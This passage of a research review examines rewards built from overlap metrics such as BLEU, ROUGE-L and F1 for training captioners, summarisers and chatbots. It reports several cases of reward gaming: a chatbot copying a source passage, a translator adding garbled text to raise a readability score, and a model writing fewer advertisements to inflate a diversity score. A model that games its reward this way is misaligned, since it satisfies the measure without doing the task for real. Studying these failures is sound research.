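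The effect of selecting for higher scores also depends on the size of rare errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study errors that are independent of quality. If quality has an upper limit and the errors follow an exponential distribution, quality eventually stops improving but doesn't fall. If very large errors are common enough compared with very large differences in quality, selecting for higher scores becomes harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest that combining several metrics might help, but leave the question open. Based on the shared-error model, the answer probably depends on whether the large errors occur in all the metrics at once.

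These results about extreme scores don't transfer directly to overlap metrics, which can't exceed 1. With a single reference, a perfect ROUGE-L requires the reply to be identical to the reference after normalisation, so only the human's reply gets a perfect weighted sum. The reward would be harmless if a chatbot could always produce that reply, but the chatbot has to respond without seeing the reference. Training therefore raises its expected score over all the possible references, which favours hedges and stock phrases.

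*Consequences of Misaligned AI* describes another way a reward can cause harm, through the qualities it leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that overall value must eventually fall if pushing any quality too far in either direction leads to something impossible or undesirable, and if at least one omitted quality can fall far enough. The first condition holds, for example, when qualities compete for a limited resource and each has diminishing returns. If either condition fails, pushing the omitted qualities to their minimum may not reduce overall value, because the qualities that the reward counts are improving.

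The paper's example is a recommendation system with four qualities, whose squares can add up to no more than 100. The highest possible total is 20, with 5 of each. If the reward counts only two of the qualities, optimisation drives those to 7.07 each. If the other two fall to zero, the total is 14.1.

In a short chat reply, words added to match the reference can displace words that answer the question. Matching a few more words does little to improve a reply that is already on topic, while readability and consistency can fall a lot. Adding a second or third overlap metric hardly helps, because none of the three measures whether the reply is true or fits the conversation. A score for either would add new information to the sum.

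Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that regularly changing the reward can avoid the decline. At each step, the designer rewards the qualities that matter most in the current state, then revises the list before optimisation has gone too far. For a chatbot, this would mean having people read its replies during training and changing the reward when they notice a new fault, instead of keeping the weights on BLEU, ROUGE-L and F1 fixed.

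## Experiments that trained on several metrics at once

In image captioning and summarisation, people have preferred the output of models trained on several metrics to that of models with only ordinary training. The evidence for dialogue is weaker. In the main experiment on casual conversation, people rated replies from the model trained on several metrics as more coherent but lower in quality than those from ordinary training. Several other dialogue experiments relied on automatic scores. Few of the experiments included a human comparison between a combined reward and a single metric, so it is often unclear whether the combination itself helped.

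### Four overlap metrics for image captions

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr*, trained a network to describe photographs from COCO, a collection in which every image has at least five captions written by people. One of their rewards combined four kinds of overlap metric:

$$r=0.5\,\text{BLEU-1}+0.5\,\text{BLEU-2}+\text{BLEU-3}+\text{BLEU-4}+\text{CIDEr}+5\,\text{METEOR}+2\,\text{ROUGE-L}$$

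CIDEr, a metric designed for captions, gives more weight to word sequences that are rare in the collection. The researchers weighted the metrics so that their magnitudes were roughly equal. They began with ordinary training, then switched to policy gradient. To estimate the value of each word, they had the model finish the caption several times from that point and averaged the rewards.

| Training | BLEU-4 | METEOR | ROUGE-L | CIDEr |
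|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.294 | 0.251 | 0.531 | 0.947 |
| BLEU-4 only | 0.346 | 0.249 | 0.550 | 0.966 |
| CIDEr only | 0.333 | 0.249 | 0.548 | 0.995 |
| Four-metric mixture | 0.332 | 0.257 | 0.550 | 1.013 |
| SPICE and CIDEr | 0.322 | 0.251 | 0.544 | 1.000 |

Training on the mixture improved every metric, whereas training on BLEU-4 or CIDEr alone slightly lowered METEOR. The mixture even raised CIDEr more than training on CIDEr alone did. A fairly simple network trained on the mixture beat the top five entries on the COCO leaderboard on every metric.

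The metrics had similar magnitudes but different influence on training, because a metric's influence depends on how much it varies. At the ordinary model's test scores, METEOR makes up 27% of the total reward and the four BLEU terms make up 29%. But METEOR accounts for only 12% of the gain from training on the mixture, while the BLEU terms account for 46%.

Experienced raters then judged captions for 492 test images as bad, okay, good or excellent, with three raters for each caption. They rated 38% of the ordinary model's captions as at least okay, compared with 87% of a separate sample of human captions. The model trained on the mixture did significantly better than the ordinary one (p = 0.003). These ratings contradict Liu, Zhu and colleagues' own statement that optimising the leaderboard's metrics "does not translate into better captions".

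The last model in the table produced even better captions. Its reward was SPIDEr, an equally weighted sum of CIDEr and SPICE. SPICE compares the objects, attributes and relationships mentioned in a caption with those in the references. The share of captions rated at least okay was 4 percentage points higher for this model than for the one trained on the four-metric mixture (p = 0.014), even though it scored lower on all four metrics. For a photograph of a fire engine, the model trained on the mixture described a red bus, while the SPIDEr model described a red fire truck.

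SPICE alone was a poor reward because it ignores grammar and repetition. The model trained on it described one photograph with phrases like "on a street with a bus on the street with a bus". Liu, Zhu and colleagues use this failure to distinguish two requirements for a metric. It should give high scores to captions that people like, and people should like the captions that get high scores. SPICE meets the first requirement but not the second, and studies that correlate a metric with ratings of existing text mostly test the first.

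### ROUGE with entailment

Pasunuru and Bansal tested three rewards, separately and in pairs: ROUGE-L, their weighted version of ROUGE, and their entailment classifier, which checks whether each sentence follows from the reference. When they used two rewards, they alternated between them instead of adding them. They continued some ordinary training throughout. These are their results for news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail.

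| Reward | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 36.07 | 18.27 |
| ROUGE-L | 36.66 | 18.93 |
| Entailment | 36.44 | 20.15 |
| Weighted ROUGE | 37.00 | 19.84 |
| ROUGE-L and entailment | 37.13 | 19.94 |
| Weighted ROUGE and entailment | 37.10 | 20.02 |

Training on both entailment and ROUGE-L raised ROUGE-L more than training on ROUGE-L alone. People compared summaries of 100 articles from the last model in the table with those from an earlier system that had only ordinary training. They found the new summaries more relevant in 55 cases and less relevant in 34, and more readable in 54 and less readable in 33. By a sign test, a gap at least as large as either of these would occur by chance about 3% of the time.

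The improvement in the summaries could have come mostly from ROUGE, since Pasunuru and Bansal didn't ask people to rate summaries from a model trained on ROUGE alone. The result is therefore limited evidence for combining dissimilar metrics, such as ROUGE and entailment, rather than more similar ones, such as ROUGE and BLEU. The four overlap metrics also beat ordinary training in the captioning experiment.

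Their automatic measurements suggest that the two rewards overlapped. The average entailment score was 27.21% for summaries from ordinary training, 28.23% after training on ROUGE-L and 28.98% after training on entailment itself. Training on ROUGE-L, which doesn't measure entailment, therefore produced more than half the improvement that training on entailment did.

The comparison between SPIDEr and the four-metric mixture is better evidence, because the network, images and training method were the same for both. SPICE can detect a wrong object, and CIDEr discourages the endless repetition that SPICE doesn't penalize. This fits the earlier model in which averaging works best when metrics don't share errors. However, SPICE also agrees with human ratings better than the other metrics do, so SPIDEr's advantage may come from including a better metric rather than from combining two dissimilar ones.

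### Human ratings of casual conversation

Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022), in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, released a library called RL4LMs for training language models on arbitrary rewards. One of their tests used DailyDialog, the collection of everyday conversations. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write the next message from the previous five. The reward was

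$$r=0.25\,\text{METEOR}+0.75\,\text{intent match}$$

A classifier sorts messages into categories such as informing, asking a question or giving a direction. Intent match is 1 if the reply falls into the same category as the reference and 0 otherwise. It affects the reward more than one would expect from the weights, since matching the intent adds 0.75, while raising METEOR from 0.2 to 0.3 adds only 0.025.

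The researchers trained models using a KL penalty with both PPO, a standard algorithm, and NLPO, their own variant, which restricts the model to its more likely words. They applied each algorithm directly to GPT-2 and to a version that had already received ordinary training on DailyDialog. Three people rated each of 100 replies per model on five-point scales.

| Training | Coherence | Quality |
|---|---|---|
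| None | 3.84 | 3.20 |
| Ordinary | 3.96 | 3.59 |
| Reward only, PPO | 4.18 | 3.32 |
| Reward only, NLPO | 4.18 | 3.35 |
| Ordinary, then reward with PPO | 3.99 | 3.48 |
| Ordinary, then reward with NLPO | 4.13 | 3.58 |

Human raters scored models trained only on the reward about 0.22 points higher on coherence than models given ordinary training, but about 0.25 points lower on quality. The paper's summary table marks reward training as the winner with human raters on this task, though it won only on coherence. Averaging the two ratings gives almost identical scores (3.75 and 3.77 for the reward-only models, 3.78 for ordinary training).

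Ordinary training followed by NLPO gave the best result, improving coherence without reducing quality. PPO after ordinary training produced no clear gain on either scale, so the algorithm may have mattered as much as the reward.

According to the paper's main text, the raters judged fluency and quality (how appropriate a reply was), but the table of results has a column for coherence instead of fluency. If coherence and fluency are the same scale, reward training made the replies better written but less appropriate.

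The three published sample conversations are consistent with that reading, though they are too few to establish a pattern. When a shop assistant recommends a radio, the reward-only NLPO model replies, "Well. Well. I had no idea when it was, and didn't care." The model with ordinary training produces "Good. Well, what else I need?", which is less grammatical but suits a customer.

The raters also agreed with each other only slightly. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was between 0.11 and 0.25. The significance tests look unreliable too, because a quality gap of 0.11 was significant in one comparison and a gap of 0.16 was insignificant in another, despite similar numbers of ratings. The experiment gives no good reason to think the reward improved the chatbot overall, but it doesn't show serious damage either.

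### Training to a target instead of a maximum

Moskovitz and colleagues used the same model, data and two rewards in the experiment described earlier, where they gave each score a target. The rise and fall in their evaluation score came from runs that trained on one reward at a time, without a KL penalty.

To find the best combination, they fitted a curved surface to the evaluation scores from all these runs and located its highest point, at a METEOR score of about 0.23 and an intent score of about 0.48. This point is an estimate, since none of the runs reached it.

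They then used these two values as the targets. In their constrained method, the model has to reach both targets while staying as close to the starting model as possible, instead of earning as much reward as it can minus a KL penalty. The advantage that training uses is

$$A=\Big(2-\sum_{i=1}^{2}\tanh \xi_i\Big)A_{\text{KL}}+\sum_{i=1}^{2}\tanh(\xi_i)\,A_i$$

*A*₁ and *A*₂ are the advantages for METEOR and intent, and *A*_KL is the advantage for staying close to the starting model. The adjustable weights, tanh ξ₁ and tanh ξ₂, stay between −1 and 1. METEOR's weight grows if METEOR averages 0.20, but if METEOR stays at 0.25 for long enough, the weight becomes negative and training pushes METEOR back down.

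This version ended with the highest evaluation score of the five methods compared, ahead of PPO with fixed weights. A similar version, in which the scores could exceed their targets, scored nearly as high. The comparison was reasonably fair, because Moskovitz and colleagues used ten preliminary runs to choose the fixed weights and ten to find the targets. The constrained method was also more stable when they trained for three times as long.

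Setting the targets 10% lower made the evaluation score rise faster at first but level off sooner, while setting them 10% higher led to over-optimisation. Targets that allowed for the correlation between the two rewards worked better than targets set at the turning points from the separate runs. To reduce the number of preliminary runs, the researchers also tried a search that adjusts the targets during training. It achieved good scores in one longer run, although in one case it settled on a combination that wasn't the best available.

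There is a serious caveat. No person rated the quality of these replies. The evaluation score was

$$\text{score}=\frac12\left(\frac{\text{SacreBLEU}+\text{ROUGE-2}+\text{BLEU}}{3}+\frac{U+V+L}{3}\right)$$

where *U* and *V* measure the variety of three-word sequences in the replies and *L* is the length of the longest reply. The researchers rescaled each part to run from 0 to 1 over the range they had observed in the single-reward runs. They say openly that they were looking for a score that would show Goodhart's law for both rewards, and weren't trying to model human preferences. The rise and fall is therefore partly a result of how they chose the score. It shows that the constrained method can stop training near a known turning point, but not that people would have noticed a decline after METEOR passed 0.23.

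Rescaling also magnified very small differences. BLEU stayed at around 0.003 during training, so a change of 0.001 could move the BLEU part of the score across much of its range.

Using the method with a trustworthy measure would be more expensive. Moskovitz and colleagues suggest pausing training occasionally to collect human ratings. Someone training on BLEU, ROUGE-L and F1 could do the same, but would need enough ratings at each pause to detect when quality starts to fall.

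### A reward that led to copying

*Blending Reward Functions via Few Expert Demonstrations* (2023) describes a chatbot that answers questions using a given passage. Its reward is a weighted combination of two scores. SacreBLEU compares the reply with a human reply. BERTScore uses a language model to compare the meaning of words in the reply and the passage, and is meant to stop the chatbot from inventing facts.

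The researchers had an expert compare 25 pairs of replies, then weighted the scores so that the reward agreed best with the expert. This takes much less work than training a reward model on thousands of comparisons, but 25 pairs from existing language models can't be used to predict how a chatbot will behave after training on the reward.

The experiments tested the reward on two datasets. MultiDoc2Dial contains questions about documents such as government advice pages, and FaithDial contains conversations in which replies should be faithful to a short passage.

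| | SacreBLEU | ROUGE-L | BERTScore with passage | F1 with passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiDoc2Dial, ordinary training | 25.38 | 41.13 | 91.10 | 51.61 |
| MultiDoc2Dial, combined reward | 31.15 | 43.28 | 91.45 | 51.81 |
| FaithDial, ordinary training | 13.69 | 39.58 | 95.13 | 75.49 |
| FaithDial, combined reward | 12.75 | 36.98 | 98.79 | 94.71 |

All four scores rose on MultiDoc2Dial, but on FaithDial the replies became less like the human ones, and SacreBLEU fell even though it was part of the reward. The F1 between the replies and the passage was 94.71, which means that the chatbot was copying the passage almost word for word.

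In one sample, a user who wants to become an accountant asks about accounting. The reply begins, "Accounting has been called the 'language of business', measures the results", and continues to the end of the passage. The chatbot removed the word "which", making the sentence ungrammatical. The reply contains no false statements, but it is not conversational.

The paper adds the four scores into a total, which rises from 223.89 to 243.23 on FaithDial. F1 with the passage accounts for 19.22 of those 19.34 points, so a reader who saw only the total would mistake the copying for a large improvement.

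The difference between the datasets may come from passage length, which averages 27 tokens in FaithDial and 106 in MultiDoc2Dial. Copying a short passage produces a reply of normal length, but copying a long one would usually lower SacreBLEU a great deal.

### The MultiWOZ combined score

MultiWOZ is a collection of more than 10,000 conversations in which one person helps another with tasks such as finding a hotel or booking a restaurant. Researchers usually rank systems on it by a composite score:

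$$\text{Combined}=\text{BLEU}+\tfrac12\,(\text{Inform}+\text{Success})$$

Inform is the percentage of conversations in which the system offers a suitable place or service. Success is the percentage in which it also supplies everything the user asked for, such as a phone number. BLEU ranges from 0 to 100.

Under this formula, a one-point rise in BLEU adds as much to the score as a one-point rise in both Inform and Success. *One Model, Multiple Goals* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) lists results for ten systems, including these three.

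| | BLEU | Inform | Success | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars | 19.9 | 88.9 | 78.0 | 103.4 |
| ProTOD | 8.9 | 91.7 | 83.3 | 96.4 |
| MORE | 18.7 | 92.5 | 84.8 | 107.35 |

ProTOD completes more tasks than Mars but scores 7 points lower overall because its BLEU is 11 points lower. ProTOD prompts a large language model without training it on MultiWOZ, whereas Mars learned from that dataset how the human helpers usually phrase their replies. All three prompted systems in the list have a BLEU of about 9, and all the trained ones have at least 15. The difference in BLEU probably reflects familiarity with the dataset's wording more than the quality of the writing. ProTOD also uses nearly seven times as many different words as Mars.

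The combined score would have another flaw as a reward, because Inform and Success are each either 0 or 100 for a single conversation. If a system can already complete the task, every reply in a GRPO group may score 100 on both, and only BLEU will distinguish them.

Suppose four attempts all succeed and have BLEU scores of 5, 10, 10 and 15. Their combined scores are 105, 110, 110 and 115, and their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, the same as BLEU alone would give. This happens more often as the system gets better at its task, until training consists mostly of imitating the wording of the references. One remedy would be to stop counting BLEU once it reaches an acceptable level.

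### Weights that change during training

Ichihara and Jinnai start from the problem that GRPO tends to improve whichever reward is easiest. Their method, AW-GRPO, measures the slope *s*ₖ of each reward over recent training steps and updates its weight αₖ:

$$\alpha_k\leftarrow\frac{\alpha_k\,e^{-\eta s_k}}{\sum_j\alpha_j\,e^{-\eta s_j}}$$

Weight shifts from rewards that are rising fast to those that are stagnant or falling. The constant η sets how quickly the weights react, and each weight has an upper and a lower limit.

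They tested it on the same task as MO-GRPO, translation into easy Japanese with BLEURT and readability as the rewards.

| | BLEURT | Readability |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| GRPO, fixed weights | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| AW-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.80 |

Plain GRPO again made the translations more readable but less accurate. AW-GRPO prevented the loss of accuracy, though it didn't raise the BLEURT score, which reached 0.70 when the researchers trained on BLEURT alone. GPT-4o-mini chose AW-GRPO's translations over plain GRPO's 74.5% of the time. No human raters took part in this comparison.

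One example shows how plain GRPO achieved its readability score. Both models translated a sentence identically, but the one trained with plain GRPO then added a garbled version in Latin letters. This raised readability from 0.74 to 1.0, because the formula is designed for Japanese, and lowered BLEURT from 0.83 to 0.72. If the two metrics are weighted equally, the output with the garbled line scores 0.86 and the clean one 0.785.

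The clean translation scores higher than the garbled one only if BLEURT's weight is above 0.70. In AW-GRPO that weight averaged 0.69, at which the garbled version still scores slightly higher (0.807 to 0.802). Changing the weights discouraged the trick but did not fix the fault in the readability score that made it work.

In a second test, the model had to write five advertisements for each prompt. The rewards were BLEU, BLEURT and a score for diversity among the five. The model trained with fixed weights did not write all five advertisements for any of the 500 test prompts. The diversity score was averaged over however many advertisements the model wrote, and the researchers think the model optimized for that score and not for the other two. The model trained with AW-GRPO failed on only four prompts.

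A simple format check that penalised rule-breaking fixed this problem for both methods. AW-GRPO then produced more varied advertisements than plain GRPO and fewer of the wrong length (34 out of 2,500, compared with 50). But a program that predicts which advertisement people would click on picked plain GRPO's 74.8% of the time. When the researchers also required certain keywords, it picked AW-GRPO's 72.2% of the time. These results don't show a consistent advantage for changing the weights.

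MORE, a system by Li and colleagues, also changes the weights during training. ByteDance uses it for customer service and sales calls connected with its Douyin app. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, scores replies for naturalness, faithfulness, coverage of the customer's needs and other qualities, and ROUGE compares them with human replies. The method estimates how strongly each reward would change the model's parameters, ranks the rewards from strongest to weakest, and gives them evenly spaced weights, which for six rewards are 1, 5/6, 4/6 and so on down to 1/6.

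MORE's weighting rule is nearly the opposite of AW-GRPO's. MORE gives the most weight to the reward with the strongest effect on the model, while AW-GRPO reduces the weight of the reward that is improving fastest. Both papers report better results than with fixed weights, so it is hard to conclude that either rule is right.

MORE also handles factual accuracy separately. The system has to get facts about customers right, such as their credit limit or the interest on a loan. In early experiments, adding a reward for accuracy to the rewards for good writing made training unstable and lowered both accuracy and writing quality. Li and colleagues therefore train the model on factual questions first, then use that trained model as the reference model for the KL penalty while they train it further to write better replies.

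| Sales data | BLEU | ROUGE | Naturalness | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 47.49 | 64.13 | 1.65 | 1.55 |
| Fixed weights | 46.79 | 63.04 | 0.97 | 1.44 |
| Factual and writing rewards together | 46.73 | 62.87 | 1.22 | 1.39 |
| No factual training | 47.02 | 63.88 | 1.43 | 1.27 |

Fixing the weights reduced naturalness far more than it reduced BLEU or ROUGE. But DeepSeek-R1 scored naturalness in both training and this evaluation, so some of the gain from changing the weights may come from fitting its scoring. Human ratings partly address this concern. Professional annotators rated 241 replies per system and scored MORE higher than ordinary training and two other methods. The automatic ratings also had a Spearman correlation of 0.77 with the human ones. However, the annotators didn't compare changing weights with fixed ones.

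ByteDance also tested the system on real customers for 14 days. Sales among people it reached by phone rose by 30%, and customer satisfaction rose by 1.12%. It replaced a sales system that followed a fixed script and a customer-service system that looked up prepared answers. Any competent language model might have improved on these, so the results are weak evidence about how to combine rewards. Higher sales also don't show that the conversations were better.

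### BLEU, ROUGE-L and F1 together

None of these rewards combines exactly BLEU, ROUGE-L and F1. The closest evidence on how the three interact comes from *Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO*, which trained a 2-billion-parameter model on each of several overlap metrics separately. The model answered questions about audiobook recordings. The study didn't test F1 under that name, but the balanced form of ROUGE-1 is essentially the same calculation.

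| Reward | BLEU | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27.74 | 56.66 | 51.26 | 53.01 |
| None (ordinary training) | 40.88 | 65.13 | 61.50 | 64.64 |
| BLEU | 44.90 | 68.56 | 64.88 | 68.48 |
| ROUGE-1 | 38.81 | 68.87 | 64.76 | 60.65 |
| ROUGE-L | 37.95 | 68.68 | 65.44 | 59.27 |
| METEOR | 37.69 | 66.99 | 62.63 | 70.25 |

Each reward produced the best score on its own metric, usually with somewhat lower scores on the others. All of them improved on the starting model, but the model trained on ROUGE-L scored lower on BLEU and METEOR than the model trained the ordinary way. Answer length may explain the differences, though the study doesn't report it. BLEU penalises short answers and METEOR gives extra weight to covering the reference, so if the ROUGE models gave shorter answers, that would explain their poor scores on both.

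Training on BLEU raised ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L to within 0.31 and 0.56 points of the scores reached by training on them directly, so adding them to a BLEU reward would improve them little. It could also lower BLEU if ROUGE-L and F1 vary more than BLEU and therefore dominate the sum, since training on the ROUGE metrics gave BLEU scores 6 to 7 points lower than training on BLEU did. These are predictions from runs that each trained on one metric, and the paper leaves combined rewards to future work. It also has no human ratings, and its questions about recordings have far fewer good answers than a message in a casual chat.

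LAPDOG, the role-playing chatbot discussed earlier, is the closest match in dialogue because its developers trained it on all three metrics together. But the small study in which people rated its replies can't separate the effect of the reward from that of the damaged conversations. A proper test would be to train the same chatbot with and without the three-metric reward, using intact conversations, and have people compare the replies.

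## Do strong models and good references make BLEU a safe reward?

Training on BLEU can turn a modern language model that only continues text into a fairly helpful assistant. In one set of experiments, it worked almost as well as training on a reward model. But in later tests by another group, training on BLEU did worse than ordinary training on the same references. It also made a model that was already a good assistant slightly worse. Nearly all this evidence comes from requests, such as explaining a fact or writing a headline, rather than open conversation.

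### Choosing between two chatbot answers

The case for BLEU rests mainly on *BLEUBERI*, in which Chang and colleagues began by measuring how often BLEU agrees with human votes. The votes came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users send a request to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. They used about 900 requests, excluding ties and very short or very long texts. Language models wrote the references, and the answer with the higher BLEU score counted as the winner under BLEU.

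| Method of choosing | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference from Qwen2.5-0.5B (a tiny model) | 60.9% |
| Always the longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, one reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | over 72% |
| BLEU, five references from different models | 74.2% |
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model, 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

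The paper reports 75.6% for the larger reward model in its introduction but 77.6% in the section describing the experiment. The lower figure would put the model within 1.4 points of BLEU and below the smaller reward model. With about 900 pairs, each percentage has a margin of error of roughly three points, so BLEU was close to the reward models whichever figure is correct.

This is much better than BLEU's record in chat. If a metric and human ratings are normally distributed with correlation ρ, they rank a random pair of replies in the same order with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π. In 2016, Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.36 for BLEU-2 on Twitter, which corresponds to about 62% agreement. The comparison is rough, partly because Chang and colleagues left out ties, which are the hardest pairs to order.

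One of their examples suggests that the agreement comes partly from BLEU rewarding answers in the requested format. A user asked whether some investment advice was fraudulent and wanted the answer in JSON, a structured data format. Both chatbots correctly answered that it was. The JSON answer had a higher BLEU, 8.7 out of 100 compared with 2.7 for the plain prose answer, because the reference also used JSON. In another example, the better answer earned credit for headings in the two requested languages and for the correct population figure.

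BLEU did poorly on mathematics and reasoning, where the same result can be written in many ways. ROUGE-L and the harmonic mean of BLEU and ROUGE-L matched users' judgments about as often as BLEU did. Averaging BLEU with a reward model's score, after putting both on the same scale, worked better than either alone. This fits the earlier model of averaging, since a reward model that doesn't use a reference should make different mistakes from a metric that counts matching words.

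### Long references

Gemini 2.5 Pro is a much stronger model than GPT-4o, yet its references were less useful. They were on average 4.5 times as long as the answers, compared with 1.6 times for Claude's. Across the reference models, BLEU tended to agree less with users when the gap in length was larger (a correlation of −0.78). Chang and colleagues suspect that the many unmatched word sequences in long texts obscure the informative ones.

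The brevity penalty is another possible explanation. If the reference is 4.5 times as long as one answer, a second answer 10% longer than the first gets a brevity multiplier 51% higher. If the reference is only 1.6 times as long, the advantage is 16%. With very long references, the longer answer therefore usually gets the higher BLEU score. A good reference has to be about the right length as well as come from a capable model.

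### What has changed since 2016

Several conditions favour BLEU here that didn't hold for the Twitter chatbots. The first is that the answers are longer. A nine-word reply contains only six runs of four words. If each run had a 5% chance of matching the reference, independently of the others, there would be a 74% chance of no match. For a 200-word answer, that chance would be less than one in 20,000. Scores for long answers therefore depend much less on smoothing and on single lucky matches.

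Chatbots also share conventions. When asked to compare two products, most restate the question, use headings and bullet points, and finish with a summary. A reference from one model therefore resembles a good answer from another far more than two strangers' tweets resemble each other. Requests to chatbots also tend to determine part of the answer, such as a population figure or a file format, whereas an invitation to the cinema determines almost none of the reply.

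Finally, a strong starting model rarely writes gibberish, so training has less of it to amplify. None of these changes makes BLEU better at detecting a reversed meaning.

### Training on BLEU

Chang and colleagues then used BLEU as the reward in GRPO. They started with the base versions of Qwen2.5, at 3 and 7 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B. Base models have learned to continue text but haven't been trained as assistants. The Llama model handled requests so poorly that the researchers first gave it ordinary training on 50,000 examples.

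The prompts came from the same 50,000 examples, and most were related to writing. People wrote about 45% of the references in the collection, and language models wrote the rest. The researchers had each base model answer all the prompts, computed BLEU against the references, and kept the 5,000 prompts with the lowest scores. They trained for one pass through these prompts, with eight sampled answers and one reference per prompt.

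The table shows averages over four benchmarks of requests, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. Ordinary training used the same prompts and references as BLEU.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Ordinary, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Ordinary, 1,250 steps | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| BLEU reward, 1,250 steps | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
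| Reward model, 1,250 steps | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Developer's own assistant version | 51.2 | 39.6 | 40.1 |

For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, BLEU produced nearly 90% of the improvement that the reward model did. For the smaller Qwen model, it produced about 60%. A random reward didn't help the larger model and harmed the smaller one, so the gains came from BLEU and not just from reinforcement itself. The older translation experiments had left this in doubt.

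The BLEU reward compares less well with ordinary training. One pass of ordinary training involves far fewer updates than one pass of GRPO. When the researchers ran ordinary training for as many steps as GRPO, which took nine passes, it beat the BLEU reward on both Qwen models and matched it on Llama. Anyone with references good enough for a BLEU reward can train on them directly, which also takes less computation because the model doesn't have to generate eight answers to every prompt. Chang and colleagues point out that no comparison between two such different methods is strictly fair, but their results give little reason to prefer the BLEU reward to longer ordinary training.

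Training on BLEU also worked well on a separate set of creative requests, where a single reference might be expected to be most restrictive. The larger Qwen model scored 66.7 after training on BLEU, 67.2 after training on the reward model and 60.4 after one pass of ordinary training.

The 7-billion-parameter model did slightly worse when trained with BLEU than with the reward model, and almost all of the difference comes from MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with follow-ups and the benchmark closest to a conversation. The model scored 70.8 there with BLEU and 76.8 with the reward model. This gap may well be chance, because in smaller runs with only 1,000 prompts, the scores were 73.0 with BLEU and 72.6 with the reward model.

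### Hard prompts and different references

The smaller runs also show how much the method depends on its training data. All of them used Qwen2.5-7B, whose starting average was 34.3.

| Prompts (1,000) | Reward | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest | BLEU, original reference | 45.3 |
| Random | BLEU, original reference | 40.7 |
| Easiest | BLEU, original reference | 33.4 |
| Hardest | BLEU, o4-mini reference | 42.9 |
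| Hardest | BLEU, Claude reference | 42.4 |
| Hardest | BLEU, Llama-3.1-8B reference | 41.9 |
| Hardest | BLEU, Gemini reference | 34.6 |
| Hardest | BLEU, five references | 44.2 |
| Hardest | BLEU and ROUGE-L, five references | 41.6 |
| Hardest | Reward model | 44.1 |
| Hardest | BLEU and reward model, original reference | 43.9 |

"Hardest" here means lowest BLEU before training. Some of these are probably prompts that the base model failed to answer at all. In a published example, someone asks for headlines about a new biofuel and the base model responds with programming code and some Korean. BLEU easily separates that from an attempt at headlines, as it separated irrelevant replies from relevant ones in the early chatbot studies. Training on BLEU brought no improvement on the easiest prompts, where such failures should be rarer.

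Gemini's references failed almost completely. Besides the general problem with long references, training capped answers at 512 tokens, while Gemini's references averaged 670. So the model often couldn't write enough to avoid the brevity penalty, however good its answer was.

References from Llama, a weaker model, worked nearly as well as Claude's. Across the five models that supplied references, BLEU's agreement with users had a correlation of only 0.34 with the results of training. With five data points, that is indistinguishable from zero, though Chang and colleagues call it moderately strong. Agreement also failed to predict how well a combination of BLEU and the reward model would work as a reward. The combination agreed with users more often than BLEU or the reward model alone, but training on it worked no better than training on the reward model and slightly worse than training on BLEU.

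The run with BLEU and ROUGE-L is the nearest thing in these experiments to a composite of overlap metrics. Its reward was the harmonic mean of the two scores, and it finished 2.6 points below the run that used BLEU alone with the same five references. A harmonic mean depends mostly on the lower score, which is usually BLEU, so the combined reward was probably quite similar to BLEU, and it is hard to say why it did worse. Some of the gap may be ordinary variation between training runs. There is no sign that adding ROUGE-L helped.

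### "Certainly!"

Before training on BLEU, the two Qwen models rarely began an answer with "Certainly!". Afterwards, the smaller model began 51.6% of its answers that way, and the larger one 27.1%. A sudden increase like this often means that a model has learned to raise its reward without giving better answers.

Chang and colleagues doubt that the BLEU reward caused this habit, because fewer than 1% of the references contain the phrase, so it adds almost no overlap. Training on the reward model produced a similar habit with "Sure!", which appeared in 70.6% and 35.2% of answers. The Llama models developed neither habit. The researchers suspect that GRPO amplified a tendency already present in Qwen.

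That seems right, because GRPO credits every token in an answer equally. If answers that open with "Certainly!" are more likely to go on to address the request, they will score higher on average, and training will reinforce the opening along with the rest. The extra word lowers the single-word precision of a 300-word answer by only about 0.3%. This habit is harmless, but training could reinforce a worse one in the same way if it happened to accompany good answers and lowered the score as little.

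### How strong is the evidence of quality?

The benchmark scores come from a language model, and such judges have their own weaknesses, so Chang and colleagues also used two human annotators. For 120 requests, the annotators compared the larger Qwen model's answers after training on BLEU with its answers after training on the reward model. Neither knew which answer was which, and the researchers had removed openings like "Certainly!" from the answers.

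One annotator rated the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good as that of the model trained with a reward model in 67.5% of cases. The second did so in 52.5%, and preferred the other model's answer in the remaining 47.5%. On the 63 requests where both annotators expressed a preference, their agreement was only fair (kappa 0.34). Both were co-authors of the paper, though they hadn't helped to design the comparison. The study makes it unlikely that training on BLEU is disastrous, but it is too small to establish that the two models are equally good.

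The researchers also report that training on BLEU made answers more factual. They used VeriScore, a program that splits an answer into claims and searches the web for evidence of each one. Answers from the model trained on BLEU scored higher than those from the model trained on the reward model on two sets of questions (89.0 to 87.0 and 54.2 to 50.5) and roughly the same on a third.

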